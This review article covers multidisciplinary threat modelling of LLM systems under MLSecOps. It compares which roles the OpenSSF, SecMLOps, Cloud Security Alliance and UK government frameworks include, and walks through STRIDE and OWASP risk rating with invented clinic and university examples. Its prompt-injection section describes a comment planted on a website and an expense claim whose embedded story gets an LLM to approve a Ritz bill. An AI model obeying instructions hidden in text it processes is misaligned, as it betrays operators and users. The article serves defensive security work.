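# Multidisciplinary security review of LLM systems: product owners, end users and ethics in MLSecOps

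## What MLSecOps is and how a threat model is made

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of developing and running a machine-learning system, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished product. Much of the work is technical, such as encrypting data, checking downloaded models for hidden code and limiting who can retrain models. But people also have to decide what could go wrong and which problems deserve effort, which can't be settled with a scanner. In a multidisciplinary review, security staff, builders, product owners and people who speak for users or ethics assess the same system. They often use a threat model, a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether that is enough.

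### From DevOps to MLSecOps

DevOps combines software development and operations. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Patrick Debois and the Agile Conference of 2008, and describes a conflict between developers, who wanted to release changes often, and operators, who wanted to keep the software stable. A DevOps team shares both aims and automates the steps from development to release. Each change goes into a common code base, passes automated tests and reaches users through a standard pipeline, a practice called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment).

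Security did not keep up as software releases became faster. According to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), attackers turned to misconfigured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages while many organisations still treated security as a checkpoint at the end of a release. DevSecOps moved security checks earlier in development. Tools scan code and its dependencies inside the pipeline, and developers learn to write secure software from the start.

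MLOps applies DevOps to machine learning, where the product's behaviour depends on data as well as code. A team therefore has to version its data, reproduce its experiments and watch for drift, which occurs when real-world data no longer resembles the training data. It also has to retrain its models, and this continuous training is the clearest addition to the DevOps pipeline. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) dates the concept of MLOps to 2015. The term has no settled definition, and *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) sorts the definitions in the literature into eight types. One type treats MLOps as an extension of DevOps, as does *Machine Learning Operations* (2024), and the term MLSecOps depends on this definition.

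MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps did to DevOps, and TechTarget's *MLSecOps* explains it in nearly those terms. It differs from DevSecOps in what needs protection, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists as data, software and models. So a team that already scans its code also scans downloaded model files for tampering and checks where its training data came from, because an attacker who slips bad examples into that data can change the model without changing the code. OpenSSF divides the lifecycle into nine stages and puts threat modelling in the first, planning and design. Retraining is a reason to revisit the threat model, since new data can introduce a threat that nobody could have foreseen at the design stage.

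The security engineer Eugene Neelou says in *Introducing MLSecOps* (2022) that he coined the term MLSecOps in 2017. Robust Intelligence (2023), a vendor, gives the same year, but in a blog post by someone who had organised a competition with Neelou, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The term had appeared in research by 2021, in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*. The variant SecMLOps, which names the same practice, comes from a paper by Xinrui Zhang, then a doctoral student at Carleton University, who presented it in December 2022 and later developed it into the framework of 2026. When the security company Protect AI (2023) opened an online MLSecOps community, it listed bias, fairness and explainability among the topics, alongside attacks on models. The term could therefore include ethical questions early on, although a press release is weak evidence of how practitioners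 handled them.

### The parts of an LLM system and the people around it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An LLM system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, interface and users. The prompt is everything the model receives for a given answer. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's message and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. Tools allow the model's output to trigger actions. The model produces a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by searching a database or sending an email.

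*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi, describes three ways an organisation can obtain the model. It can call a provider's model through an API (a programming interface, usually over the internet), run a ready-made model on its own machines, or train one itself. The choice largely determines how much of the system the organisation's reviewers can inspect.

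People in several roles work on such a system. A data scientist explores the data and builds or selects models. A machine-learning engineer puts a model into production, where it has to run reliably, and maintains the pipelines that retrain and monitor it. The security engineer reviews designs, looks for ways to abuse them and makes sure controls such as access limits are in place. The product owner decides what the system is for, which features it gets and when it ships. These decisions also affect security. For example, deciding whether an assistant can send messages or only draft them may change what an attacker can achieve more than any filter does.

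An end user uses the finished system but did not build it. An affected third party is a person or organisation that does not use the system but can be harmed by it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to an LLM. If no end user takes part in a review, a user proxy, such as a domain expert or a tester, can speak for them. OpenSSF and Zhang and colleagues both publish lists of roles, which lean towards technical roles.

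### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so the work can start before any code exists. Much of modern practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains why he words them as he does.

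Shostack begins with "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, or the part of it that is about to change. He avoids the word "building" because it invites people to re-examine everything they have already built. He also replaced an earlier "you" with "we" because "you" made security sound like an outsider's interrogation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says builders of a generative-AI system should document at least its data flows, assumptions and design decisions.

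The next question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately broad. Specialists can argue at length over what counts as a threat, and executives often cannot connect technical details to the losses that worry them. Both groups can answer a plain question, and their answers can include problems that don't involve attackers.

The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" can be to reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. In Shostack's example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents. The pictures would be a burden to secure and nobody would use them again, so the team decides not to collect them. A security engineer could not normally make that decision alone, because it changes the product.

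The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Manifesto changes to "Did we do a good enough job?" At first Shostack had mechanical checks in mind, such as whether there is a diagram and whether the team found threats, filed them as tickets and fixed them. He later added whether the work was worth the effort and whether the participants would do it again. Testing also helps answer the question. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, as an attacker or a careless user might, and their findings show what the threat model missed.

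The Manifesto says "Everyone" should take part in threat modeling, and it recommends a diverse team with experts from different functions. However, it also says it is not a how-to guide, and both it and Shostack's advice are based on long experience rather than measured comparisons of different kinds of team. Their agreement is good evidence of what practitioners recommend, but much weaker evidence that mixed teams find more threats.

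### Data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Teams usually answer the first question by drawing a data-flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: external entities (people or outside systems), processes (software that does something with data), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. A trust boundary is a line across the diagram where data passes between zones that the team trusts to different degrees, for example from the open internet to a hospital's servers. Analysts generally let components in the same zone trust each other and examine every flow that crosses a trust boundary.

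Nagaraja and Bahsi drew such a diagram for a healthcare assistant adapted from an open-source design. It contains five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, thirty-three data flows and eight trust boundaries. They drew the model as a process because, had they drawn it as a data store, the method would not have led them to ask whether someone could impersonate the components that feed it, or whether it could end up with excessive rights. If the model had been behind a provider's API, they would have drawn it as an external entity, and the main worries would have been impersonation and missing records of who did what. A reviewer who accepts the diagram without discussion therefore also accepts part of the threat list.

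Many teams fill that list using STRIDE, a set of six threat categories whose initials form the name. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it at Microsoft in *The threats to our products* for use during design. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes how to check each element of the diagram against the categories. The examples in this table come from Nagaraja and Bahsi's analysis.

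| Category | Meaning | Example in an LLM health system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An attacker passes off a fake model update as genuine, and the model then gives faulty medical advice |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An attacker manipulates the response of an outside knowledge base, and the model makes a wrong recommendation |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Someone alters the query log and denies having sent a malicious query |
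| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | A user asks for a sample record resembling a named patient's and receives real details |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of complex medical queries delays answers that doctors need |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An attacker uses a badly protected API key to change the model's parameters |

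### Why LLM systems strain the method

The tampering example in the table is a case of prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers have a dependable remedy for that one. They send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data can never act as a command. With an LLM this separation is missing. Instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens, and, as ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* puts it, nothing in that sequence marks off commands from information. (Developers do label the system prompt and the user's turn, and train models to give priority to the former, but a label of this kind makes obedience likelier without enforcing it.)

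In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves them in a web page, image or document that the system will later process. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) reports planting a harmless indirect injection on his own website, a comment asking any LLM that summarises the page to recommend his training courses. He also imagines an employee adding a story to an expense claim about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve the occasional extravagance than to argue. Without other controls, the LLM processing the claim approves a bill for the Ritz.

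Shostack calls prompt injection currently unsolvable, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine considers a full remedy unlikely, because the attack exploits the ability people buy the product for, which is following instructions in ordinary language. If they are right, the team cannot fully prevent injection, so its answer to the third question has to be limiting which records and tools an injected instruction could reach and whose permissions it could use. The answer may also require several departments to act at once. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection at two points in their diagram, in the flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. Security staff would filter the flow and data scientists would train the model to refuse, but Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that the two groups often work independently.

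A second difficulty is that most LLM systems pick each token partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Security requirements, however, are usually absolute, such as the rule that no patient sees another patient's record. The opinion piece concludes that testers can give only statistical assurances about such a system. These assurances can be weak. If an injected instruction has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it fifty times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success, and would need roughly 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The question "Did we do a good job?" then has no yes-or-no answer, and somebody must decide what failure rate the organisation can tolerate.

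An LLM system can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. In a review, harm means damage to a person, group or organisation, whether or not an attacker caused it. A model may hallucinate, meaning that it produces false statements. Users may rely on it too readily, and its answers may carry bias from the training data. STRIDE gives little help in finding such cases because most of its categories assume an attacker. The Manifesto also warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

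PHANTOM-B is Shostack's attempt to fill the gap for teams that use LLMs without training them. It lists eight prompts for the second question: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), answers that nobody can explain, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He keeps the data-flow diagram unchanged and STRIDE for the system as a whole. The list is new (July 2026) and rests on his judgement as a practitioner. It is also written from the business's point of view. Under bias, he names three threats to the company: giving bad answers, being seen to give them, and breaking the law. The rejected job applicant appears only indirectly, as a legal problem.

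The healthcare study shows how easily a careful analysis can leave out harm of this kind. Nagaraja and Bahsi place over-reliance outside their scope and assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy. They state this openly, and any threat model needs limits. But for a system that advises patients, the assumption excludes what may well be the most likely cause of injury. One established way to look for such effects is an impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people, made before or during its use. It starts from the people affected, whereas a threat model usually starts from the components.

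### An invented example: a clinic's assistant

As an example, an invented clinic uses an LLM assistant to handle patient messages. The assistant reads each message and the patient's record, drafts a reply and books appointments. Patients write through a web portal. The assistant service behind the portal is ordinary software that assembles the prompt, calls the model and carries out the tool requests in the model's output. An outside provider hosts the model, which the clinic reaches through an API. The clinic keeps four data stores: the patient records, the appointment calendar, a queue of draft replies and a log. A booking tool can write to the calendar. Staff check every draft before it goes out, but bookings take effect without approval.

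| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Portal | Messages and attachments, sometimes about a child or an elderly parent |
| Portal | Assistant service | The message and the identity of the account holder |
| Other hospitals and laboratories | Patient records | Letters and test results |
| Patient records | Assistant service | Medical history, current medicines, recent letters |
| Appointment calendar | Assistant service | Free appointment times |
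| Assistant service | Model provider | A single prompt with the system prompt, the message, extracts from the record and the free times |
| Model provider | Assistant service | A draft reply, a request to book, or both |
| Assistant service | Draft queue, then staff | The draft reply |
| Staff | Portal, then patient | The reply as corrected and approved |
| Assistant service | Booking tool, then calendar | The appointment |
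| Booking tool | Portal, then patient | A confirmation of the appointment |
| Assistant service | Log | Prompts, outputs and bookings |

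## Which roles the published frameworks include

Several organisations have published lists of who should review data flows, such as the twelve in the clinic's table, and identify what can go wrong with each. The lists differ most over people outside the technical team. A patient could take part in the clinic's review by adding a threat and arguing about the remedy. The clinic could instead consult her before it decides, or inform her afterwards. It could also protect her without contacting her, for example by encrypting her record.

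Four documents are detailed enough to compare. OpenSSF's guide dates from August 2025, and the SecMLOps framework of Zhang and colleagues dates from January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) covers language models and AI agents as well as older kinds of machine learning. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has since become the basis for a European standard.

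The UK code mostly lists organisations by their relation to the AI system, whereas OpenSSF, Zhang and colleagues and the Cloud Security Alliance list jobs. Developers create or adapt the system, system operators deploy it in their infrastructure, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. The clinic would be a system operator, and a developer too if it built the assistant service itself.

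| Stage | OpenSSF | Zhang and colleagues | Cloud Security Alliance | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Product security engineer, solution architect, AI/ML engineer | Business stakeholder with outside security experts, then solution architect | Leadership, product or project team, data scientists, machine-learning engineers, security engineers | Developers, system operators, sometimes data custodians |
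| Data and model development | Product security engineer throughout; data, software, test, AI/ML and infrastructure engineers and data scientist at different points | Data engineer, data scientist, software engineer, DevOps engineer, MLOps engineer | Data and compliance teams, privacy team, data scientists, machine-learning engineers | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| Release | Product security engineer, AI/ML engineer, infrastructure engineer | MLOps engineer, SecMLOps engineer | Machine-learning engineers, data scientists, product or project team | Developers, system operators |
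| Operation and monitoring | Product security engineer, AI/ML engineer | MLOps engineer, SecMLOps engineer | Machine-learning engineers, data scientists, product or project team, site reliability engineer | Developers, system operators |

The rows are approximate because OpenSSF's nine stages do not line up with the four that Zhang and colleagues use. OpenSSF puts a security engineer in all nine stages, while the Cloud Security Alliance shows security engineers only at design. This contrast is less meaningful than it looks, because the Alliance's table is probably unfinished on this point. The Alliance states that it has left cybersecurity roles for a later paper, but it also describes a security team with duties at every stage.

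The next table sorts the same documents by the people whom a technical team might leave out.

| Person | OpenSSF | Zhang and colleagues | Cloud Security Alliance | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Not in the stage table | Takes part and sets security strategy | Takes part at design, release, monitoring and model updates | Not named |
| End user | Not in the stage table | Not among the eight roles | Receives the results | Informed and protected; employees can report risks |
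| Affected third party | Not in the stage table | Not among the eight roles | Not among the stakeholders | Supported after an incident |
| Person responsible for ethics | Not in the stage table | Not among the eight roles | No separate role | Not named |

### Product owners

OpenSSF matches each stage with threats from a 2023 list of ten machine-learning threats by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It considers all ten relevant to planning and design, the stage that includes the first threat model, and assigns this stage to a product security engineer, a solution architect and an AI/ML engineer. OpenSSF illustrates its roles with fictional characters. Pang, the product security engineer, reviews design documents and gets controls such as access limits into product roadmaps. The product owner usually owns the roadmap, so Pang's job depends on a role missing from the stage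 table.

The OpenSSF table also omits Guinevere, the security governance lead, although OpenSSF makes her the person who defines what "secure enough" means. The guide also introduces a head of data and a chief AI officer. OpenSSF says it left executives out of the table because the paper concentrates on "the more technical roles", so it would be unfair to read the omission as a claim that product decisions don't affect security.

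The guide also focuses on classic machine learning, which OpenSSF thought the industry had neglected amid the interest in LLMs. OWASP's 2023 list fits that focus, since it includes data poisoning and model theft but has no separate entry for prompt injection. A team building an LLM assistant should therefore be wary of copying the threats or the roles unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues begin their list of eight roles with a business stakeholder, whom they liken to a product owner or project manager. This person sets the high-level security strategy and policies, and oversees how the organisation carries them out during development and operation. The role requires a basic understanding of cybersecurity and risk management. The stakeholder consults outside experts for deeper knowledge, particularly in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

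At the planning stage, the stakeholder names the business goals, describes the setting the system will run in, and works out with those experts which laws and standards apply. This stage also includes listing the assets, modelling threats, assessing risks and setting the first security requirements. It is less clear who leads the threat modelling, because the role descriptions assign it to the solution architect, who needs deep expertise in it, but the architect takes the central role only in the next stage, design. An organisation adopting the framework would probably have to bring the architect in earlier. It should also check the summary table of roles before writing job descriptions from it, because the knowledge requirements for the data scientist and the data engineer appear to be swapped.

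The Cloud Security Alliance involves product teams at more named stages than anyone else, from design to the release of a new model. This suits LLM systems, which can gain new permissions long after launch. However, the Alliance describes the product team's work as guiding the vision and ranking use cases, and gives the team no security task. Zhang and colleagues give their business stakeholder a security task, which makes that role stronger as written.

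Under the UK code, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document its business requirements, the security risks and how to reduce them. This is largely a product owner's work, but each organisation can decide who does it. In a small clinic, it might be the practice manager.

### End users

The Cloud Security Alliance says customers want to know whether a machine-learning system uses their data for training, whether that data could leak to another customer, and whether the model will retain it after they leave. They also care about reliability and explanations of the output. Most of these are design questions. If the clinic's patients objected to training on their messages, the objection would need to come before training, because removing someone's data from a finished model is difficult. Yet the Alliance's table of stages lists external customers only as consumers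 of the model's results.

In the UK code, end-users are employees and UK consumers who use an AI system for any purpose. The clinic's staff clearly qualify, and patients writing through the portal probably do too. The government says it created the group because the code expects developers, system operators and data custodians to inform and protect these people. The code names the parties with primary responsibility for twelve of its thirteen principles. It lists developers under all twelve, system operators under eleven, data custodians under three and end-users under none. It names no party with primary responsibility for the remaining principle, which covers communication with end-users and affected entities.

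Under the code, users mostly receive information. The code is voluntary, but within it "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. System operators shall tell users how and where the system uses and stores their data, give them guidance that covers the system's limitations and likely failures, and announce model updates before making them. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model shall also share its written reasons for that choice with users.

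Under one provision on threat modelling, developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must tell the system operator, who must then tell the users. The message should describe the risk and its possible impact, and recommend what to do about it. Prompt injection seems to qualify in almost any LLM system that reads outside text. For the clinic, this means warning patients that a letter from another hospital could contain hidden instructions. Staff who check the drafts can use that warning, but patients can do little with it except stop using the portal.

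The code does give some end-users a more active part. Under the code, organisations should encourage employees to identify and report security risks, which would let a receptionist raise a problem with the assistant, but patients have no equivalent channel. End-users also share the duty to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, but this gives them no say in the design.

Under the code, a developer "shall" include the data custodian in internal discussions of the system's requirements and data needs if the custodian belongs to the developer's organisation. This rule requires participation at the right moment, and the government could have written a similar one for user representatives, at least for systems whose users an organisation can easily reach. The government also recommended independent security testers, but specified that they should have technical skills relevant to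 the system, which would exclude most nurses and patients.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In its announcement, ETSI (2025) promised protection for end users and said its requirements were for stakeholders ranging from developers and vendors to integrators and operators. A full European standard followed, which techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces to the UK code and to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. One of the thirteen principles in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) covers communication with end-users and affected entities, so users are again people to inform. *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary by the software-architecture project arc42, describes that principle as guidance on data use, limitations, failures and security updates.

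The standard also lists background documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the AI Exchange from OWASP. ETSI classes these references as informative, so an organisation can conform to the standard without following them, including any advice they give on who should be in a review team.

### Affected people and ethics

The UK government added "affected entities" to its stakeholder groups after a public call for views in 2024. This is a welcome addition, but the group is oddly defined as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. The wording may be a slip, since the government then explains that these individuals do not necessarily interact with the system. Taken literally, the definition excludes some of the people who most need protection. If a mother writes to the clinic about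 her son and the assistant drafts the wrong advice about his medicine, the error affects the boy directly, so he falls outside the group.

Affected people would gain little from a better definition. The UK government mentions them in one recommendation, under which developers and system operators should support end-users and affected entities during and after a cyber security incident. Organisations should document the process and agree it in contracts with end-users, but the boy has no contract with anyone. The recommendation also applies only to cyber security incidents, and a wrong answer without an attack would probably not count as one.

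The case study that Zhang and colleagues chose for their framework shows the same gap. It concerns a pedestrian detection system, and the evaluation tests defences against attacks and how much those defences reduce performance. Pedestrians are clearly affected third parties, since a missed detection could kill them, yet none of the eight roles represents them. Engineers would want to protect pedestrians, but somebody also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for fewer missed people, and drivers and pedestrians may not agree. The case study is also weak evidence for how the framework would work with an LLM, because the system recognises people in images and has no prompts or conversation.

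Ethics appears in the documents mainly as a personal quality or a rule. OpenSSF describes its data scientist, Daniel, as concerned with ethical outcomes as well as performance, but places him in experimentation and pipeline development, after others have decided what the system is for. Zhang and colleagues put ethical guidelines under governance and compliance, where an organisation turns external rules into internal procedures.

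The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer to the problems of LLM systems by including bias, inappropriate responses, hallucinations and toxicity among the things a team should monitor in a language model. Its stage table assigns monitoring to machine-learning engineers, data scientists, the product team and a site reliability engineer, who keeps the service running. These people can count outputs that a filter marks as toxic, but they are less well placed to judge whether a polite and fluent reply would lead a frightened patient to put off seeing a doctor. The table lists the privacy team, whose work the Alliance connects with ethical practice, only at data preparation. Legal duties to assess a system's impact can also bring in other people.

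The UK government and ETSI both treat AI security as part of cyber security, and neither set out to design an ethical review. An organisation that wants a multidisciplinary review will have to take its roles from more than one document.

### The case for a short technical list

OpenSSF maps roles to stages partly so that an organisation can see who is accountable at each point. This is useful because, if six people from different departments share responsibility for the booking tool's permissions, each may assume that another has checked them. Naming one engineer also lets the clinic know whom to ask when the tool books something it shouldn't.

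A short list of roles is also quicker to work with. Continuous training can deploy a new version of the model whenever new data arrives, which is more often than a panel of nurses and patients could meet. Even at the design stage, each additional participant makes a meeting harder to arrange, and a team under pressure to ship may skip the meeting.

Some security tests require specialist knowledge, which is presumably why the UK code asks for testers with technical skills. One example is testing for membership inference attacks, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Testers with these skills may be scarce. In the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, respondents doubted that the market could supply the skills needed to implement the code. Explaining attacks to laypeople also takes time that these experts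 could spend testing.

Informing end-users also makes more sense than inviting them to a review because the code's definition covers millions of people. Only a handful can attend, and they may not resemble the rest, whereas clear guidance can reach everyone.

### The case against it

The argument from ownership supports letting only a few people decide, but it is a much weaker argument for hearing only from them. The UK code's rule on data custodians keeps responsibility with the developer and still requires the developer to include someone else. Similarly, a clinic could make its security engineer answerable for the threat model but require that a nurse see it first.

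Competence, meanwhile, depends on the question. Suppose a mother writes through her own portal account about her sixteen-year-old daughter's cough. The assistant reads the daughter's record and drafts a sensible reply that mentions her current medicines, including a contraceptive her mother doesn't know about. A hurried member of staff finds the draft medically correct and sends it. Nobody has attacked the system, and every component has worked as designed. The team might have found this threat under information disclosure in STRIDE, but someone would first have had to realise that the person writing and the person in the record often have different interests. A receptionist or a school nurse probably deals with this every month. A solution architect may never have thought about it. (One invented example is no evidence about mixed teams in general.)

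The objection about speed is stronger for routine retraining than for design. A system's purpose and permissions change less often than its model, so the clinic could consult users when it proposes a new tool or a new group of patients and leave ordinary retraining to engineers. The UK government expects organisations to repeat threat modelling when a new setting or configuration option brings security risks, and the clinic could consult users then too. OpenSSF argues for early security work because flaws introduced early cost more to fix if they are found only at deployment. Similarly, if the clinic learns only after launch that parents can see which medicines their teenagers take, it may have to redesign how the assistant reads records.

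A technical team also faces decisions that technical knowledge cannot settle. Under the UK code, system operators choose controls by considering, among other things, their cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk. Part of the remaining risk falls on patients, whose own tolerance isn't considered. Adding a product owner, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives the team someone with the authority to drop a feature. But the product owner works for the organisation and usually wants the product to ship. It would be a mistake to count this person as a user proxy as well without asking how much contact they have with users.

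A short list of accountable people therefore seems sensible, as long as reviewers also consult product staff and people who know the users, at least during planning and when the system's purpose or permissions change. None of the four documents prescribes exactly this arrangement. The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest on product teams, and the UK code's treatment of data custodians offers a model for the rest.

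### What is prescribed and what is done

Some of these texts are still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance planned four papers for 2025, including a threat model and a reference architecture that would cover the missing security roles. Its *MLOps Threat Model* was open for peer review until 17 April 2026. The Alliance asked for technical feedback on threats, risks and mitigations at each stage of the lifecycle, a request more likely to attract security engineers than patients. In the notice accompanying its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promised to revise the code to match ETSI's version. It had commissioned the implementation guide from a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of top risks for LLM applications, and officials reviewed each draft.

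The European standard has the firmest status. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The deadline binds those bodies but does not by itself oblige a clinic to do anything. ETSI has also produced a specification for assessing conformance. An assessor can easily confirm that an operator has issued guidance to its users, but would need to talk to some of them to learn whether they understood it.

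Support for a framework doesn't show what companies do in practice either. Eighty per cent of those who answered the UK government's call for views supported its plan for a code and a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. But the respondents were self-selected, and they were judging a proposal. A company can endorse every principle without ever inviting its product owner to a threat-modelling session, and one that follows OpenSSF's technical table may still talk to end users such as nurses every week. Evidence of who actually takes part has to come from what companies and red teamers report about their own work.

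## Threat models that rate risk for users and third parties

Reviewers can account for patients who take no part in a clinic's security review by rating the harm each threat would do to them. Teams rate threats because they can't fix everything, and a threat with a low rating may wait for years, so it matters whose losses the rating includes. The usual method counts mainly the losses of the organisation that runs the system, but some recent work tries to include those of users and third parties.

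### Sorting threats by the people they concern

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal et al., 2024) argues that existing catalogues describe attacks on LLMs but give little help in judging how severe an attack would be for a particular kind of reader. The paper proposes a risk assessment for end users and two groups of developers. Fine-tuning developers train an open model further on their own data. API developers build an application on a provider's model, over which they have little control. The paper mentions members of the public who may not know that LLMs exist, but leaves them out to concentrate on groups that security failures affect directly. This reason is questionable because a leaked medical record directly affects the patient whether or not she has ever used the system.

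The assessment starts from the ten threats in version 1.1 of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. For each threat, the reviewers begin with a scenario analysis, in which they choose the attacker most likely to exploit the weakness, imagine the worst case, and consider the attacker's motive and the access required. They then map dependencies by listing the components that the attack depends on, such as an input filter or a password system. They rate the likelihood by judging how easily the attacker could find and exploit the weakness, and whether anyone would notice. Finally, they analyse the impact by estimating the damage to the system and then to the business. A better filter lowers the likelihood but not the impact, because an attacker who gets past it can still do the same damage.

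The results go into a threat matrix with one row per threat. Each row gives causes, consequences and controls, and marks the groups that the threat concerns:

| Threat | Fine-tuning developers | API developers | End users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure plugin design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data poisoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model denial of service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
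| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure output handling (software uses the model's output unchecked) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive agency (the system has more freedom or permissions than it should) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over-reliance | No | No | Yes |
| Model theft | Yes | No | No |

Pankajakshan and colleagues mark nine threats for fine-tuning developers and seven for each of the other groups. API developers and end users share five of theirs. Some of the differences are hard to defend. The paper doesn't mark supply chain vulnerabilities for end users, although it lists a compromised system as a consequence, which would presumably harm its users too. It marks over-reliance only for end users and recommends user awareness and a review of the output. But developers and product owners decide how certain an answer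 looks on the screen, so over-reliance should have been marked for them as well.

Pankajakshan and colleagues deliberately left the columns for likelihood, impact and overall rating blank so that each organisation could use the matrix as a template. End users can therefore see from the matrix which threats concern them, but not which are worst.

The assessment also reflects the LLM products of early 2024, when the typical API application was built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The matrix's row for excessive agency covers some of the danger from tools, but no row covers an attack that spreads from one AI agent to another. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review based on 198 publications, treats this as a separate threat and rates it critical on the scale the 2024 assessment uses.

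### How the OWASP formula works

That scale is the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, designed for application security in general. It defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. The tester picks a description for each of sixteen factors, and each description has a score from 0 to 9. The last column shows how Pankajakshan and colleagues scored prompt injection against an invented university assistant.

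| Factor | Lowest option | Highest option | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | | | |
| Attackers' skill | No technical skills (1) | Security penetration skills (9) | 6 |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1) | High reward (9) | 4 |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources required (0) | No access or resources required (9) | 7 |
| Size of group | Developers or system administrators (2) | Anonymous internet users (9) | 6 |
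| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1) | Automated tools available (9) | 9 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1) | Automated tools available (9) | 5 |
| Awareness | Unknown (1) | Public knowledge (9) | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection (1) | Not logged (9) | 8 |
| **Technical impact** | | | |
| Loss of confidentiality | Minimal non-sensitive data (2) | All data (9) | 5 |
| Loss of integrity | Minimal, slightly corrupt data (1) | All data totally corrupt (9) | 0 |
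| Loss of availability | Minimal interruption of secondary services (1) | All services lost (9) | 0 |
| Loss of accountability | Attacker fully traceable (1) | Attacker anonymous (9) | 7 |
| **Business impact** | | | |
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix (1) | Bankruptcy (9) | 7 |
| Reputation damage | Minimal (1) | Brand damage (9) | 5 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation (2) | High-profile violation (7) | 5 |
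| Privacy violation | One individual (3) | Millions of people (9) | 7 |

The tester averages the eight likelihood scores. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. Impact has the same bands. Despite the multiplication sign, the tester then reads the overall severity from a grid:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
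| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP's method averages technical and business impact separately. The business average takes precedence if the tester has good information about the business, because business risk justifies spending money on repairs. In OWASP's example, a weakness with a medium likelihood, a high technical impact of 7.25 and a low business impact of 2.25 is rated low in overall severity. A tester who lacks business information should describe the technical risk in enough detail for a business representative to decide. The method therefore gives someone like a product owner a definite role in the rating, but it gives no such role to users or anyone who speaks for them.

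OWASP warns at the top of the page that people have argued about the method for years, especially about how much weight to give attackers' skill, and it points to more mature alternatives. The skill factor is a poor fit for LLM systems. More skilled attackers get a higher score, but a prompt injection may need only a sentence of plain English. If unskilled people can carry out the attack, the skill score falls, although the attack is arguably more likely. The scores for group size and ease of exploit should partly make up for this. All eight likelihood factors also assume an attacker, so harm without one has no obvious score.

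### The university's ratings

The fictional university fine-tunes an open model to answer questions about courses and administration. Students can see ordinary information, while staff can also use sensitive data such as students' income, gender and race. The university has little money for security. Its input filter compares each message with past injection attempts but misses variations on them, its password policy is weak, and it keeps logs but doesn't monitor them for attacks.

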